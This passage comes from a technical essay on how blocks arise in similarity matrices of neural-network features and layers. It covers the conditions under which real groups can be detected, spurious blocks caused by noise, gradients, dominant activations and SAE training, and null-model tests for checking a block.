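| 2,000 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 2.20 | 0.82 |

The group's eigenvalue falls as the data increase, but the edge of the bulk falls faster. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) points out that the threshold disappears if the number of inputs grows faster than the number of features, because every group's eigenvalue then eventually exceeds the edge of the bulk.

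This threshold applies to the leading eigenvectors, and other methods may still find the group. Small, tight groups are easier to find by comparing pairs of features, while large, loose groups are easier to find through eigenvectors. Four features with a mutual correlation of 0.3 have an eigenvalue of only 1.9, but each of their correlations is about twice the largest one expected by chance. A group of 101 features with a mutual correlation of 0.05 has an eigenvalue of 6, although none of its correlations would stand out.

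The edge of the bulk is less reliable for rare features. *Joint CLT for several random sesquilinear forms* (2014) states that the largest noise eigenvalue converges to the edge under a condition on the data's fourth moments, which in effect limits how common extreme values can be. If 1,000 features each fire once in 10,000 inputs, the formula puts the edge at 1.73. But about 50 pairs will fire on the same input by chance, and each produces an eigenvalue of about 2.

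### Groups in sparse graphs

Many clustering methods keep only the strongest similarities and treat them as links in a graph. If the graph has few links, there is a threshold below which no method can find the groups.

Suppose $n$ units form two equal groups. Two units have a link with probability $a/n$ if they are in the same group and $b/n$ if they are not, so each unit has $d=(a+b)/2$ links on average. When $a$ is larger than $b$, a method can do better than guessing only if

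$$a-b>2\sqrt{d}$$

Physicists predicted this threshold in 2011, and mathematicians later proved it.

For example, if 1,000 features form two groups of 500 and have nine links each on average, the difference between $a$ and $b$ must exceed 6. If $a$ is 12 and $b$ is 6, a feature has on average six links to its own group and three to the other, yet no method can find the groups, even with unlimited computing time. We could make a good guess at a feature's group from its links if we already knew which groups its neighbours belonged to, but those are just as uncertain.

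With seven links inside the group and two outside, the difference is 10, so a good method can do better than guessing. It will still make mistakes, as every method did on Ermakov's graphs just above the threshold.

If features keep twice as many links inside their group as outside it, the groups become detectable once features have more than nine links on average. Removing links to make a large graph manageable can therefore hide real groups, unless the removed links are mostly noise.

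### How noise changes the Fiedler vector

Noise changes the Fiedler vector by mixing in other eigenvectors of the Laplacian. If $E$ is the change that noise makes to the Laplacian, the new Fiedler vector is approximately

$$\mathbf{v}_2+\sum_{k>2}\frac{\mathbf{v}_k^T E\,\mathbf{v}_2}{\lambda_2-\lambda_k}\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the Fiedler value, $\mathbf{v}_2$ is the original Fiedler vector, and the other $\lambda_k$ and $\mathbf{v}_k$ are the larger eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. The amount of each eigenvector in the mixture depends on the noise divided by the gap between the two eigenvalues.

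For the six temperature features, the Fiedler value is 1.72 and the next eigenvalue is 3.00, a gap of 1.28. The next eigenvector has the same value at freezing and boiling, so adding it to the Fiedler vector moves one end of the list inwards. Adding 0.43 times this eigenvector is enough to swap freezing with its neighbour. That takes noise of about 0.55 in the numerator of the formula, but would take only 0.13 if the gap were 0.3.

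Long, narrow bands have very small gaps between eigenvalues. If 100 units each have a similarity of 1 to their immediate neighbours and 0 to all others, the first two eigenvalues after 0 are 0.0010 and 0.0039. Even slight noise can mix their eigenvectors and scramble the order. Recanati and colleagues therefore use several eigenvectors to make the ordering more reliable.

### How accurate an ordering can be

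With noisy data there is usually no order that puts the matrix exactly into Robinson form. Ghandehari and Janssen (2018), in *An Optimization Parameter for Seriation of Noisy Data*, measure how far a matrix is from it by adding up the sizes of the violations:

$$\Gamma_1=\frac{1}{n^3}\sum_{i<k<j}\left([s_{ij}-s_{ik}]_+ + [s_{ij}-s_{kj}]_+\right)$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The legal and recipe features score 0.052 in alternating order and 0 when grouped. For similarities between 0 and 1, the average difference between a matrix and the closest Robinson matrix is at least $\Gamma_1/4$ and at most $26\,\Gamma_1^{1/3}$. The upper limit is very loose. It is above 1, and therefore tells us nothing, unless $\Gamma_1$ is less than about 0.00006.

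*Matrix Reordering for Noisy Disordered Matrices* (Cai and Ma, 2022) studies how much noise a method can tolerate before it gets the order wrong. The paper considers bands in which similarity depends only on the number of steps between two units, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each similarity. It defines signal strength as the smallest distance between the true matrix in two distinguishable orders, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The table shows the signal strength each method needs to find the exact order, ignoring constant factors.

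| Method | Signal strength | For 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $\sigma\sqrt{n\log n}$ | $21\,\sigma$ |
| Adaptive sorting | $\sigma n^2$ is enough | $10{,}000\,\sigma$ |
| Spectral seriation | can fail even at $\sigma n^3$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,\sigma$ |

The best possible method searches over orders and matrices together, which takes far too long for large matrices. Cai and Ma introduced a fast method called adaptive sorting. It starts with the unit that has the lowest total similarity, since this should be at one end of the band, then repeatedly adds the unit whose row is most similar to that of the last unit added. In a real network, it could easily start with a stray feature that has few similarities instead of the end of a band.

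Spectral seriation does so badly in the table because some bands have Laplacian eigenvalues that are too close together, but these are worst cases. In simulations with 100 and 1,000 units, spectral seriation was usually second only to adaptive sorting, and it was best when similarity fell linearly. Adaptive sorting had its largest lead on bands with sharp edges. It also recovered the time order of cells better in two single-cell datasets.

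An ordering can be useful without being exact. *Consistency of spectral seriation* (Natik and Smith, 2021) studies random graphs in which links become less likely as units get farther apart. It proves that spectral seriation is consistent under certain conditions, meaning that its average error, as a share of the list's length, approaches zero as the graph grows. The probability of a link must change smoothly with position, and the Fiedler value must be smaller than every unit's expected number of links when both are scaled by the graph's size. Apart from minor technicalities, these conditions hold whenever the probability is smooth, depends only on distance, falls steadily as distance grows and never reaches zero.

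The total displacement, the sum of each unit's distance from its correct position, is then at most about $N^{2-\eta}$ for $N$ units and any $\eta$ below 1/3. For a million units, this allows an average error of around 10,000 positions, ignoring constants. The guarantee is weaker for sparser graphs, and $\eta$ must be below 1/6 if the average number of links per unit grows only as $\sqrt{N}$.

Natik and Smith reduce these errors with a second step that uses each unit's links to the units near the two ends of the first ordering. The largest error then falls to about $\sqrt{N}$ positions, or around 1,000 for a million units. Janssen and Smith (2022), in *Reconstruction of Line-Embeddings of Graphons*, had reached about the same accuracy with a more complicated algorithm, and had achieved a much smaller error for some kinds of graph.

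Giraud, Issartel and Verzelen (2021), in *Localization in 1D non-parametric latent space models from pairwise affinities*, proved that for units on a circle, the best possible guarantee on the largest error is about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ of the circle. Their general method takes too long for large matrices. Issartel, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Minimax optimal seriation in polynomial time*, found a faster method for units on a line, with a largest error of about

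$$\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

as a share of the list. Here $\alpha$ measures how steeply similarity falls with distance, and is 1 if it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the length of the list. The method has four steps:

1. It estimates how differently each pair of units relates to all the others.
2. For each unit, it uses these distances to decide which other units lie on one side of it and which lie on the other, and makes the directions consistent.
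3. It returns to the original similarities to settle comparisons that are still uncertain.
4. It sorts the units by how many others lie on each side.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives an error of about 8 positions for 1,000 units and 107 for 100,000, up to a constant factor. As the list grows, the error covers more positions but a smaller share of the list. No method can improve on this rate, even if it knows the exact similarity for every distance.

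These results have limited relevance to blocks because they assume that similarity falls steadily along the whole list. The temperature features meet this condition, but the legal and recipe features don't, since all the features in a topic have the same similarities to the rest. The theory also assumes independent errors, but correlations computed from the same inputs have related errors because one unusual passage can change many correlations at once.

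### Choosing which pairs to measure

Active seriation measures one pair of units at a time and uses the results to choose the next pair. *Active Seriation* (Cheshire and Issartel, 2026) describes an algorithm that builds the order by inserting one unit at a time.

To place a new unit, the algorithm compares it with two units already in the list. The two least similar of the three are the outermost, which shows whether the new unit lies to the left of the other two, to their right or between them. Each comparison roughly halves the range of possible positions, so placing a unit in a list of 1,000 takes about ten comparisons. Some comparisons will be wrong because the measurements are noisy, so the algorithm checks whether its results are consistent and goes back to an earlier range if they are not.

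Let $\Delta$ be the smallest drop in similarity from one position to the next anywhere in the correctly ordered matrix. When $\Delta$ is no larger than $\sigma$, finding the exact order takes about

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 n\ln n$$

measurements, apart from a constant factor, and no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. If $\sigma=\Delta$, this is about 6,900 measurements for 1,000 units, compared with 499,500 pairs.

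But when similarities lie between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ can't be much larger than $1/n$, because similarity has to fall at every step along the list. With 1,000 units and $\sigma=0.03$, the formula gives about 6.2 million measurements, or about 12 per pair. The savings are therefore largest when measurements are very precise or an approximate order is good enough.

Cheshire and Issartel tested the algorithm on simulated matrices of only ten units, with 10,000 measurements each. On a regular band, it did worse than spectral seriation and adaptive sorting, which measured all the pairs. On three less regular matrices, it stayed accurate, while the other two methods were unreliable and sometimes failed completely.

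They also describe a version that leaves out units too similar to place reliably. This makes sense for an ordering, but it would discard most members of a tight block, which a researcher looking for groups wants to keep.

Choosing which pairs of features to measure saves little work for co-activation, because one run of the network on a passage gives the activations of all its features. Active seriation could be more useful when each pair needs its own experiment, such as switching off both features together.

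### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to use more inputs, and text is usually plentiful. A program can add to its counts as it reads, so it doesn't need to store all the activations. Rare features will still limit what it can find.

Shrinkage moves noisy estimates towards a safe value. The standard version replaces a correlation matrix $R$ with $(1-w)R+wI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $w$ is between 0 and 1. This multiplies every correlation between two different features by $1-w$, so it doesn't change their ranking or the eigenvectors, and it can't repair a scrambled ordering. It is useful for methods that invert the matrix, such as those that measure whether two features are related after accounting for all the others, because it prevents eigenvalues near 0 from turning into very large numbers when the matrix is inverted.

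Shrinking similarities more when less evidence supports them changes their ranking. One simple way is to multiply phi by $n_{ij}/(n_{ij}+10)$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times features $i$ and $j$ fire together. If two features each fire twice, once together, their similarity falls from 0.50 to 0.05. If they each fire in 100 of 10,000 windows, 50 of them together, it falls only from 0.495 to 0.41.

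Another approach removes the noise bulk by keeping only the eigenvalues above its upper edge and replacing the rest with 1. In the example with a group of 11 features and 2,000 inputs, the largest chance correlation in the original matrix is about 0.11, so the group's correlations of around 0.1 don't stand out. After this step, the typical correlation is 0.06 between two members, 0.009 between a member and an outsider, and 0.001 between two outsiders. The group is now easy to see, although its correlations are lower than their true value. But the method also removes any real group whose eigenvalue lies inside the bulk.

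Regularised Laplacians help with sparse graphs, where spectral clustering may separate a few poorly connected units instead of the main groups. In the earlier example of two groups of 500 features, each feature has seven links inside its group and two outside. Dividing the groups correctly gives an Ncut of 0.44. Now add two features that are linked to each other and have, between them, only one link to the rest of the graph. Separating this pair gives a lower, and therefore better, Ncut of 0.33.

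Regularising adds a small constant to every similarity. If the constant is 0.009, each feature's total similarity rises by about 9, the average number of links. The Ncut rises to 0.72 for the two main groups and 0.91 for the pair, so the main groups now have the better score. Regularising works only with a normalised Laplacian, because adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the ordinary Laplacian's Fiedler vector. If the constant is too large, every feature has nearly the same total similarity and normalising has almost no effect.

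## How blocks appear where there are no groups

Noise can create blocks as well as hide them. Blocks can also come from gradients, a few unusual inputs, the mix of texts in a corpus and the way researchers train an SAE. Some of these blocks are accidents, while others reflect something real about the network or its data other than a group of units that work together.

### Ordered noise

Suppose we measure the correlations between 100 unrelated features on 1,000 inputs. The measured correlations vary around zero with a standard error of 0.032. We then order the features by starting with any one and repeatedly moving to the most similar feature left. The first step has 99 features to choose from, and the highest correlation among them is typically about 2.5 standard errors above zero. Later steps have fewer choices, but over the whole list neighbours have an average measured correlation of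 about 0.07. The heat map therefore has a bright stripe along its diagonal, although every true correlation is zero.

One can recognise blocks that don't reflect real groups by keeping the order and recomputing the correlations on new inputs. If the features are unrelated, the average correlation between neighbours falls to about zero.

Partitioning methods also find groups where there are none. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of units has the same probability of a link, so there are no real groups. In one example, 200 units have about four links each. A random division into seven equal groups would put about 8 links inside each group, but the best division puts about 36 inside each. The best division therefore has 63% of all links inside groups, compared with 14% for a random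 division, which gives it a modularity of 0.49.

Any particular division is very unlikely to do so well by chance. But there are more than $10^{150}$ ways to divide 200 units into seven equal groups, and the search picks one of the best. Guimerà and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the modularity of a random graph with $n$ units and $d$ links per unit:

$$Q\approx\left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^{2/3}$$

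For a graph as dense as the one Kendiukhov built from the first layer of Geneformer, which has about 194 links per feature, this gives a modularity of only about 0.05. A modularity of 0.4 would therefore be good evidence against random links in that graph, but no evidence in a graph with four links per unit.

### A gradient cut into pieces

A gradient can have an even higher modularity than a random graph. If 100 units form a chain, each linked only to the next, the best partition cuts the chain into ten groups of ten and has a modularity of 0.8. If 1,000 units form a band, each linked to the nearest ten on either side, the best partition has about 13 groups and a modularity of about 0.85. Comparing these scores with those of a random graph would not reveal that the groups aren't real, because a band does differ from a random graph, even though it has no boundaries.

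The layers of language models can form such a band. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares layers by checking whether they give each text the same nearest neighbours. The matrix for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B has a bright diagonal because layers at similar depths resemble each other. A partitioning method set to find three groups would probably return early, middle and late layers, whether or not anything changes abruptly between them.

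One sign of a gradient is that the boundaries move when the resolution changes, as they did for the temperature features. Another is the horseshoe, the arch that these features formed in the plot of two eigenvectors. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained where it comes from. They placed units at equal distances along a line and gave each pair a dissimilarity of $1-e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between them as a share of the line's length. This keeps small distances nearly unchanged but compresses large ones. For a unit at position $x$, between 0 and 1, multidimensional scaling then gives two coordinates that are approximately proportional to

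$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

apart from a constant added to the second. The first coordinate rises along most of the line but turns back slightly over the last 7% at each end, so sorting by it would misplace the most extreme units. The second has the same value at both ends, as it did for the temperature features.

Diaconis and colleagues also applied the method to 401 members of the US House of Representatives, using the share of 669 votes in 2005 on which each pair disagreed. This produced two separate horseshoes, one for each party. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 0.132, separated the parties. The eigenvectors with the next two eigenvalues, 0.0076 and 0.0063, ordered the members within each party. The parties are therefore real groups in these data, and each has a gradient inside it.

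### One strong common factor

Suppose six features all become more active in longer passages and are otherwise unrelated. Three of them have a correlation of 0.9 with passage length, and the other three have a correlation of 0.3. The correlation between any two features is then the product of their correlations with length:

| Pair of features | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both strongly related to length | 0.81 |
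| One strongly, one weakly | 0.27 |
| Both weakly | 0.09 |

The three strongly related features form a clear bright block, even though only passage length connects them. Unlike a hub, a common factor like this need not be one of the units in the matrix.

One can test for a common factor by removing the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and recomputing the matrix. If the block disappears, a single factor produced it, but a real group can also be the strongest factor in the data. In the earlier example of 11 related features among 1,000, removing the first component would erase the group. The next step is to find out which inputs drive the component.

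### Bright blocks of layers in image networks

The best-studied example involves whole layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, measured the similarity of every pair of layers in image-recognition networks of different sizes. In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers were so similar to one another that they formed a large bright square in the similarity matrix. The layers were in their natural order, so reordering could not have created the square.

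The researchers measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare layers. It asks whether two layers consider the same inputs similar:

1. Run both layers on the same inputs and subtract each neuron's average activation.
2. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs.
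3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine between the two lists.

If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations after step 1, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, the result is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is between 0 and 1, and the layers can have different numbers of neurons. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it. Stretching them in only one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because a measure that ignored such stretching could not tell layers apart when they have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

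CKA can make unrelated layers look alike when it is computed on too few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the standard formula approaches 1 even for random activations as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. For two unrelated layers with $p$ neurons each and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $p/(p+n)$. With 4,096 neurons, that is 0.89 for 500 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. This bias doesn't explain the bright squares in the image networks, because the researchers used a version of CKA that corrects for it.

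The squares came from a dominant principal component. In the layers that formed a square, the first component accounted for most of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. CKA in effect squares each component's share of the variance, so a large component can hide almost everything else. Suppose the first component holds half of the variance in two layers and is the same in both, and the other half is spread over 50 equal components that are unrelated between the layers. CKA is still

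$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+50\times0.01^2}=0.98$$

When the researchers removed the first component, the bright squares almost vanished.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked for the images responsible for the component. For each test image, they calculated how far its activations extended in the component's direction. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The dominant images, which had these large values, were the same throughout the block and looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and white backgrounds in another network with the same design but different random starting weights.

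The researchers then recomputed CKA without the most dominant 10% of images, and the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing the top 1% was enough. The layers' high similarity therefore depended on a small fraction of the images.

To check that background colour was responsible, the researchers replaced each dominant image with a solid picture in the colour of its top left pixel. Solid blue pictures activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the original photographs, while solid white pictures had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern. In networks trained on images of tissue samples, the dominant images had clear pink backgrounds in one case and large dark spots in another.

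Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the blocks, and penalising any layer whose first component held more than 20% of the variance eliminated them without reducing accuracy. In one network, a block was already visible after the first of 300 passes through the training data and changed little after the 20th, but the dominant images that produced it kept changing until much later.

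Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the block is not noise, because background colour is a real property of the images and the layers respond to it. But the block is unique to each network. When they compared layers inside the blocks of two training runs, they found low similarity. The block is evidence that one network carries a strong signal about certain images through many layers, but poor evidence that these layers do the same thing with the other images or that another network with the same design has an equivalent group.

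### Massive activations in language models

In many language models, the first token of a passage plays a role similar to that of the dominant images. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that its activations in the middle layers can grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They proved that the strongest single direction in a passage's activations must then account for at least

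$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

of the total squared size. $M$ is the squared length of the first token's activations, $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths for all the other tokens, and $\alpha$ measures how closely the others point in the same direction, from 0 to 1. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, if the first is 100 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 91%. If it is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%.

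They also tested the cause directly by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's activations then stayed within twice the length of other tokens' activations, and no single direction dominated.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that, after the layer where this growth happens, the first token's activations point in nearly the same direction for every input. An analysis that includes this token will therefore find a large similarity between any two texts. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) had this problem in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, which represented words by their average activations over all tokens. Almost any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 until he left out the first position. An erratum to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations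 in Protein Language Models* (2025) makes a similar correction, removing the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a protein because they had distorted the results.

Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Measuring the first component's share after removing the token is safer.

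Changing the similarity measure may help, but the new measure needs testing too. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of two language models and got a CKA of at most 0.015 for the trained models and at least 0.81 for untrained copies. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours gave more plausible values of 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. He attributes the strange CKA values to a few very large activations. Comparing only 24 pairs of words in layers with hundreds of dimensions may also have contributed.

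These choices affect methods that use the groups. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) describes a method that shrinks language models by merging layers with similar activations. Grouping the layers by cosine similarity gave a degenerate result in four of 13 models, so the method uses CKA for those four, although dominant inputs can distort both measures.

A dominant factor can still be important to the network. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies dimensions with extreme values in the last layer of many language models and finds that they help the models predict frequent words. Removing such a factor can make a heat map easier to interpret, but the map then leaves out part of what the network does.

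### A mixed corpus

Features can also form a block because the corpus mixes different kinds of text. Suppose two features, one for curly brackets and one for variable names, each fire in 50% of windows of code and 5% of windows of prose. Within each kind of text, they fire independently. Their phi depends on how much of the corpus is code:

| Share of code | Phi |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
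| 10% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

A hundred features that are more common in code than in prose, but otherwise unrelated, would form a large block in a matrix computed on a mixed corpus. The block correctly shows that they are all more common in code, but it doesn't show that they are related when the network processes code. Computing the matrix separately for code and for prose removes the block.

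The corpus can also affect where a group appears, and even switching from one set of mathematics problems to another can move it. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six language models with versions trained for reasoning. They computed CKA between parts of each model, reduced the matrix to one coordinate per layer, and looked for a run of neighbouring layers where this coordinate differed most between the two versions. With 87 mathematics problems as inputs, they found such a run in every pair. With problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the run overlapped the first one in only two of the six pairs, and with problems from AIME 2025 it overlapped in none.

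Careful design can rule out some causes of misleading blocks. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests whether some attention heads keep track of which pair an item belongs to. Each of 20 problems has two versions, which use the same tokens but put the two pairs in opposite orders. The researchers listed all the prompts with one order, then all those with the other. A head that tracked the pair's position would produce two blocks in the matrix, while one that tracked the item itself would produce diagonal lines linking the two versions of each problem. The heads that the researchers expected to track position produced two strong blocks. These can't come from differences in vocabulary, because both halves of the matrix contain the same tokens, or from reordering, because the researchers chose the order in advance.

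### Several features for one property

A larger SAE often divides a broad feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one feature for legal text might become separate features for contracts, wills and court rulings. Their decoder directions are likely to be similar, so they form a block in a cosine similarity matrix. But this block may represent one property in more detail rather than several parts of the network that work together.

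Near-duplicates can also dominate the eigenvectors. Ten features with a mutual correlation of 0.9 have an eigenvalue of 9.1, compared with 2 for the earlier group of 11 related features, so the first eigenvector would be concentrated on the ten near-duplicates. Duplication can distort comparisons between layers too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can make CKA fall towards zero even when two layers contain equivalent information.

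The features in a block of this kind usually have very high cosine similarities with one another and tend to match the same feature in a smaller SAE. If they also rarely fire together, they are probably alternatives that cover different cases.

Massive activations can produce a version of the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each of ten language models, changing only the random initialization. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 features that together reconstructed the dominant direction. One feature pointing exactly in that direction would have been enough, but several features that point partly in that direction work just as well if their other components cancel out, and training did not favor the single feature.

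In Llama, 62 of these features fired almost exclusively on the first token, so they would probably form a tight block in a matrix of joint firings. Another SAE would have a similar block made of different features. At most 2.6% of these features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in another run.

In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of the 50 most important features with a counterpart in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, the share was still only 44–68%, so ordinary features also vary between runs for other reasons. A block that appears in only one SAE may therefore result from that SAE's random initialization.

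### Groups built in by training

Some training methods divide features into groups from the start. Chen and colleagues propose an SAE with several groups of equal size, each with its own target for how often its features should fire. For example, the target is 10% of inputs for the first group and half as much for each group after that.

Because Jaccard similarity tends to be higher for frequent features, a Jaccard matrix could show these groups even if all the features were unrelated. The blocks might be blurred, because the method mainly stops features from firing too often. It raises a feature's activity only if the feature almost never fires, so features can stay well below their target.

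*From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes training SAEs with the assumption that similarities between representations form blocks based on meaning. In a small artificial example, it lists five family relations by category, nuclear family first and in-laws second. The average similarity between their representations was 0.72 within categories and 0.18 between them.

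Five items can be divided into two groups in only 15 ways, so the known categories would give the clearest blocks one time in 15 by chance alone. If an SAE's training favors blocks, finding them in its features is weak evidence that the original network contains them. Useful checks are whether the block boundaries match groups specified during training, and whether an SAE trained without those groups has the same blocks.

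### Colour scales

A heat map's colour scale can also exaggerate differences. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 100 unrelated features would look almost uniform even after ordering. On a scale from −0.06 to 0.06, most neighbouring pairs would have the brightest colour, because their average correlation is 0.07.

Lee and colleagues use a colour scale limited to ±0.06 to show how CKA changed during training. This makes small changes visible, but a change of 0.06 looks the same as one of 0.3. In another figure, they scale each row to its own maximum, so every row has a fully bright cell, even if the largest change in one row is a hundred times smaller than in another. They also report that the average change inside the chosen runs of layers was between 1.29 and 2.69 times the average outside them, which the colours don't show.

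Scales based on ranks can be even more misleading. If each tenth of the values has its own colour, 10% of the cells will always have the brightest colour, however small the differences are. Conversely, when a few near-duplicates set the top of a scale, a real block with similarities of 0.1 may be too dark to see.

A histogram of the similarities doesn't depend on colours or on the order of the units. It has two peaks, at 0.1 and 0.8, for the legal and recipe features, and a single peak around zero for unrelated features. A small block in a large matrix may be too small to form a visible second peak, so comparing the similarity values inside and outside the block is also useful.

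## Statistical checks on a block

A bright block can come from chance, a hub, a gradient or the mix of texts in a corpus. Statistical checks can rule out some of these explanations, but each check supports a different claim. For example, a block that is stronger than expected from shuffled data may still be one end of a gradient, and one that reappears on new documents may still have nothing to do with what the network learned.

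### Comparing a block with randomised data

To compare a block with a null model (randomised data without the groups under test), first choose a score for the block, such as the average similarity inside it minus the average similarity between its members and all other units. Then calculate the same score on $B$ randomised data sets. If $b$ of them score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

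$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

A low p-value means that the null model would rarely produce such a high score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 randomised data sets are enough for a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scanning methods found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

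A researcher can make the same mistake with blocks by trying ten resolution settings and keeping the clearest block. If each setting has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, and the settings are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. To correct for this, the researcher can run the whole pipeline, including the similarity measure, the threshold for links, the ordering, all ten settings and the choice of the clearest block, on every randomised data set. The researcher then compares the clearest real block with the clearest block from each randomised data set.

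Testing many blocks separately produces false positives. If none of Kendiukhov's 141 modules were real, testing each at 0.05 would still give about seven. Dividing the limit by 141 would correct for this, but reaching such a low p-value would take at least 2,819 randomised data sets. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes a test from brain research that needs fewer, the network-based statistic. It keeps the links that pass a threshold, finds the connected pieces, and compares the size of each piece with that of the largest piece in each shuffled data set. Using the largest piece corrects for testing all the pieces at once.

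### What each null model keeps

A null model can rule out only those explanations that it preserves:

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled group labels | The similarity matrix and the group sizes | Groups defined by other data are related to this matrix |
| Activity shuffled within each feature | How often and how strongly each feature fires | Some features fire together more than chance predicts |
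| Swapped firings | Each feature's frequency and the number of features active on each passage | Busy passages don't explain the joint firings |
| Random graph with the same number of links per unit | Which units are hubs | Hubs don't explain the groups of links |
| Random matrix with the same spectrum | All the eigenvalues | The strongest patterns belong to distinct sets of units |
| Untrained network | The texts and the network's design | Training produced the block |

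Shuffling labels is valid only if the groups come from data other than the matrix being tested, for example if a researcher defines groups by joint firing and then tests them on decoder cosines. If a clustering method chose the groups from the same matrix, random labels will almost always do worse, whether or not the groups are real. The test is also weak when there are few features. There are only ten ways to divide six features into two groups of three, so even the perfect division of the legal and recipe features has a p-value of 0.1.

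Shuffling each feature's activity across inputs is the most common null model and one of the easiest to reject. Suppose half of all passages are long, and every feature fires on 40% of long passages and 10% of short ones, independently of the other features among passages of the same length. Any two features then have a phi coefficient of 0.12. Shuffling reduces this to about zero, so all the features would appear to be related, although only passage length connects them.

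Swapping avoids this error because it preserves the number of features active on each passage. It starts from a table of which features fire on which passages. A program finds two features and two passages where one feature fires on the first passage but not the second, and the other does the reverse. It then switches the passages on which they fire, which leaves every row and column total unchanged. After many swaps, the table is random apart from these totals. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) describes a stricter version that swaps only when the two rows or the two columns have the same total. This also preserves how often features of a given frequency fire on passages with a given number of active features.

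A null model can also include patterns that a researcher has already found. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues, 2009) divided the nine rows of a small table into two clusters. When the random tables kept only the row and column totals, the clustering had a p-value of 0.011. When they also kept how often two particular pairs of columns occurred together, the p-value rose to 0.096. Those two pairs therefore accounted for much of the evidence for the clusters. For an SAE, one could keep how often near-duplicate features fire together in the random tables and test whether a block is still significant.

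Firings often come in bursts, which makes accidental overlaps vary more than they would if firings were evenly scattered. To preserve bursts, *Introduction to correlation networks* describes joining the end of each record to its beginning to form a ring, then rotating each ring by a random amount. In a corpus that mixes code and prose, one can shuffle or rotate activity separately within each, which keeps each feature's frequency in both. If the features in a block are merely more common in code, their overlap would not be higher than expected under this null model.

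Random graphs that preserve each unit's number of links are less suitable for correlations. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28. *Introduction to correlation networks* notes that constraints like this give correlation graphs many triangles of links even when the data are random. An ordinary random graph has far fewer, so almost any correlation graph would seem to have unusually tight groups by comparison. Randomising the activity and building a new graph from it is safer. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) offers another model that preserves each unit's total similarity on average and still produces valid correlation matrices.

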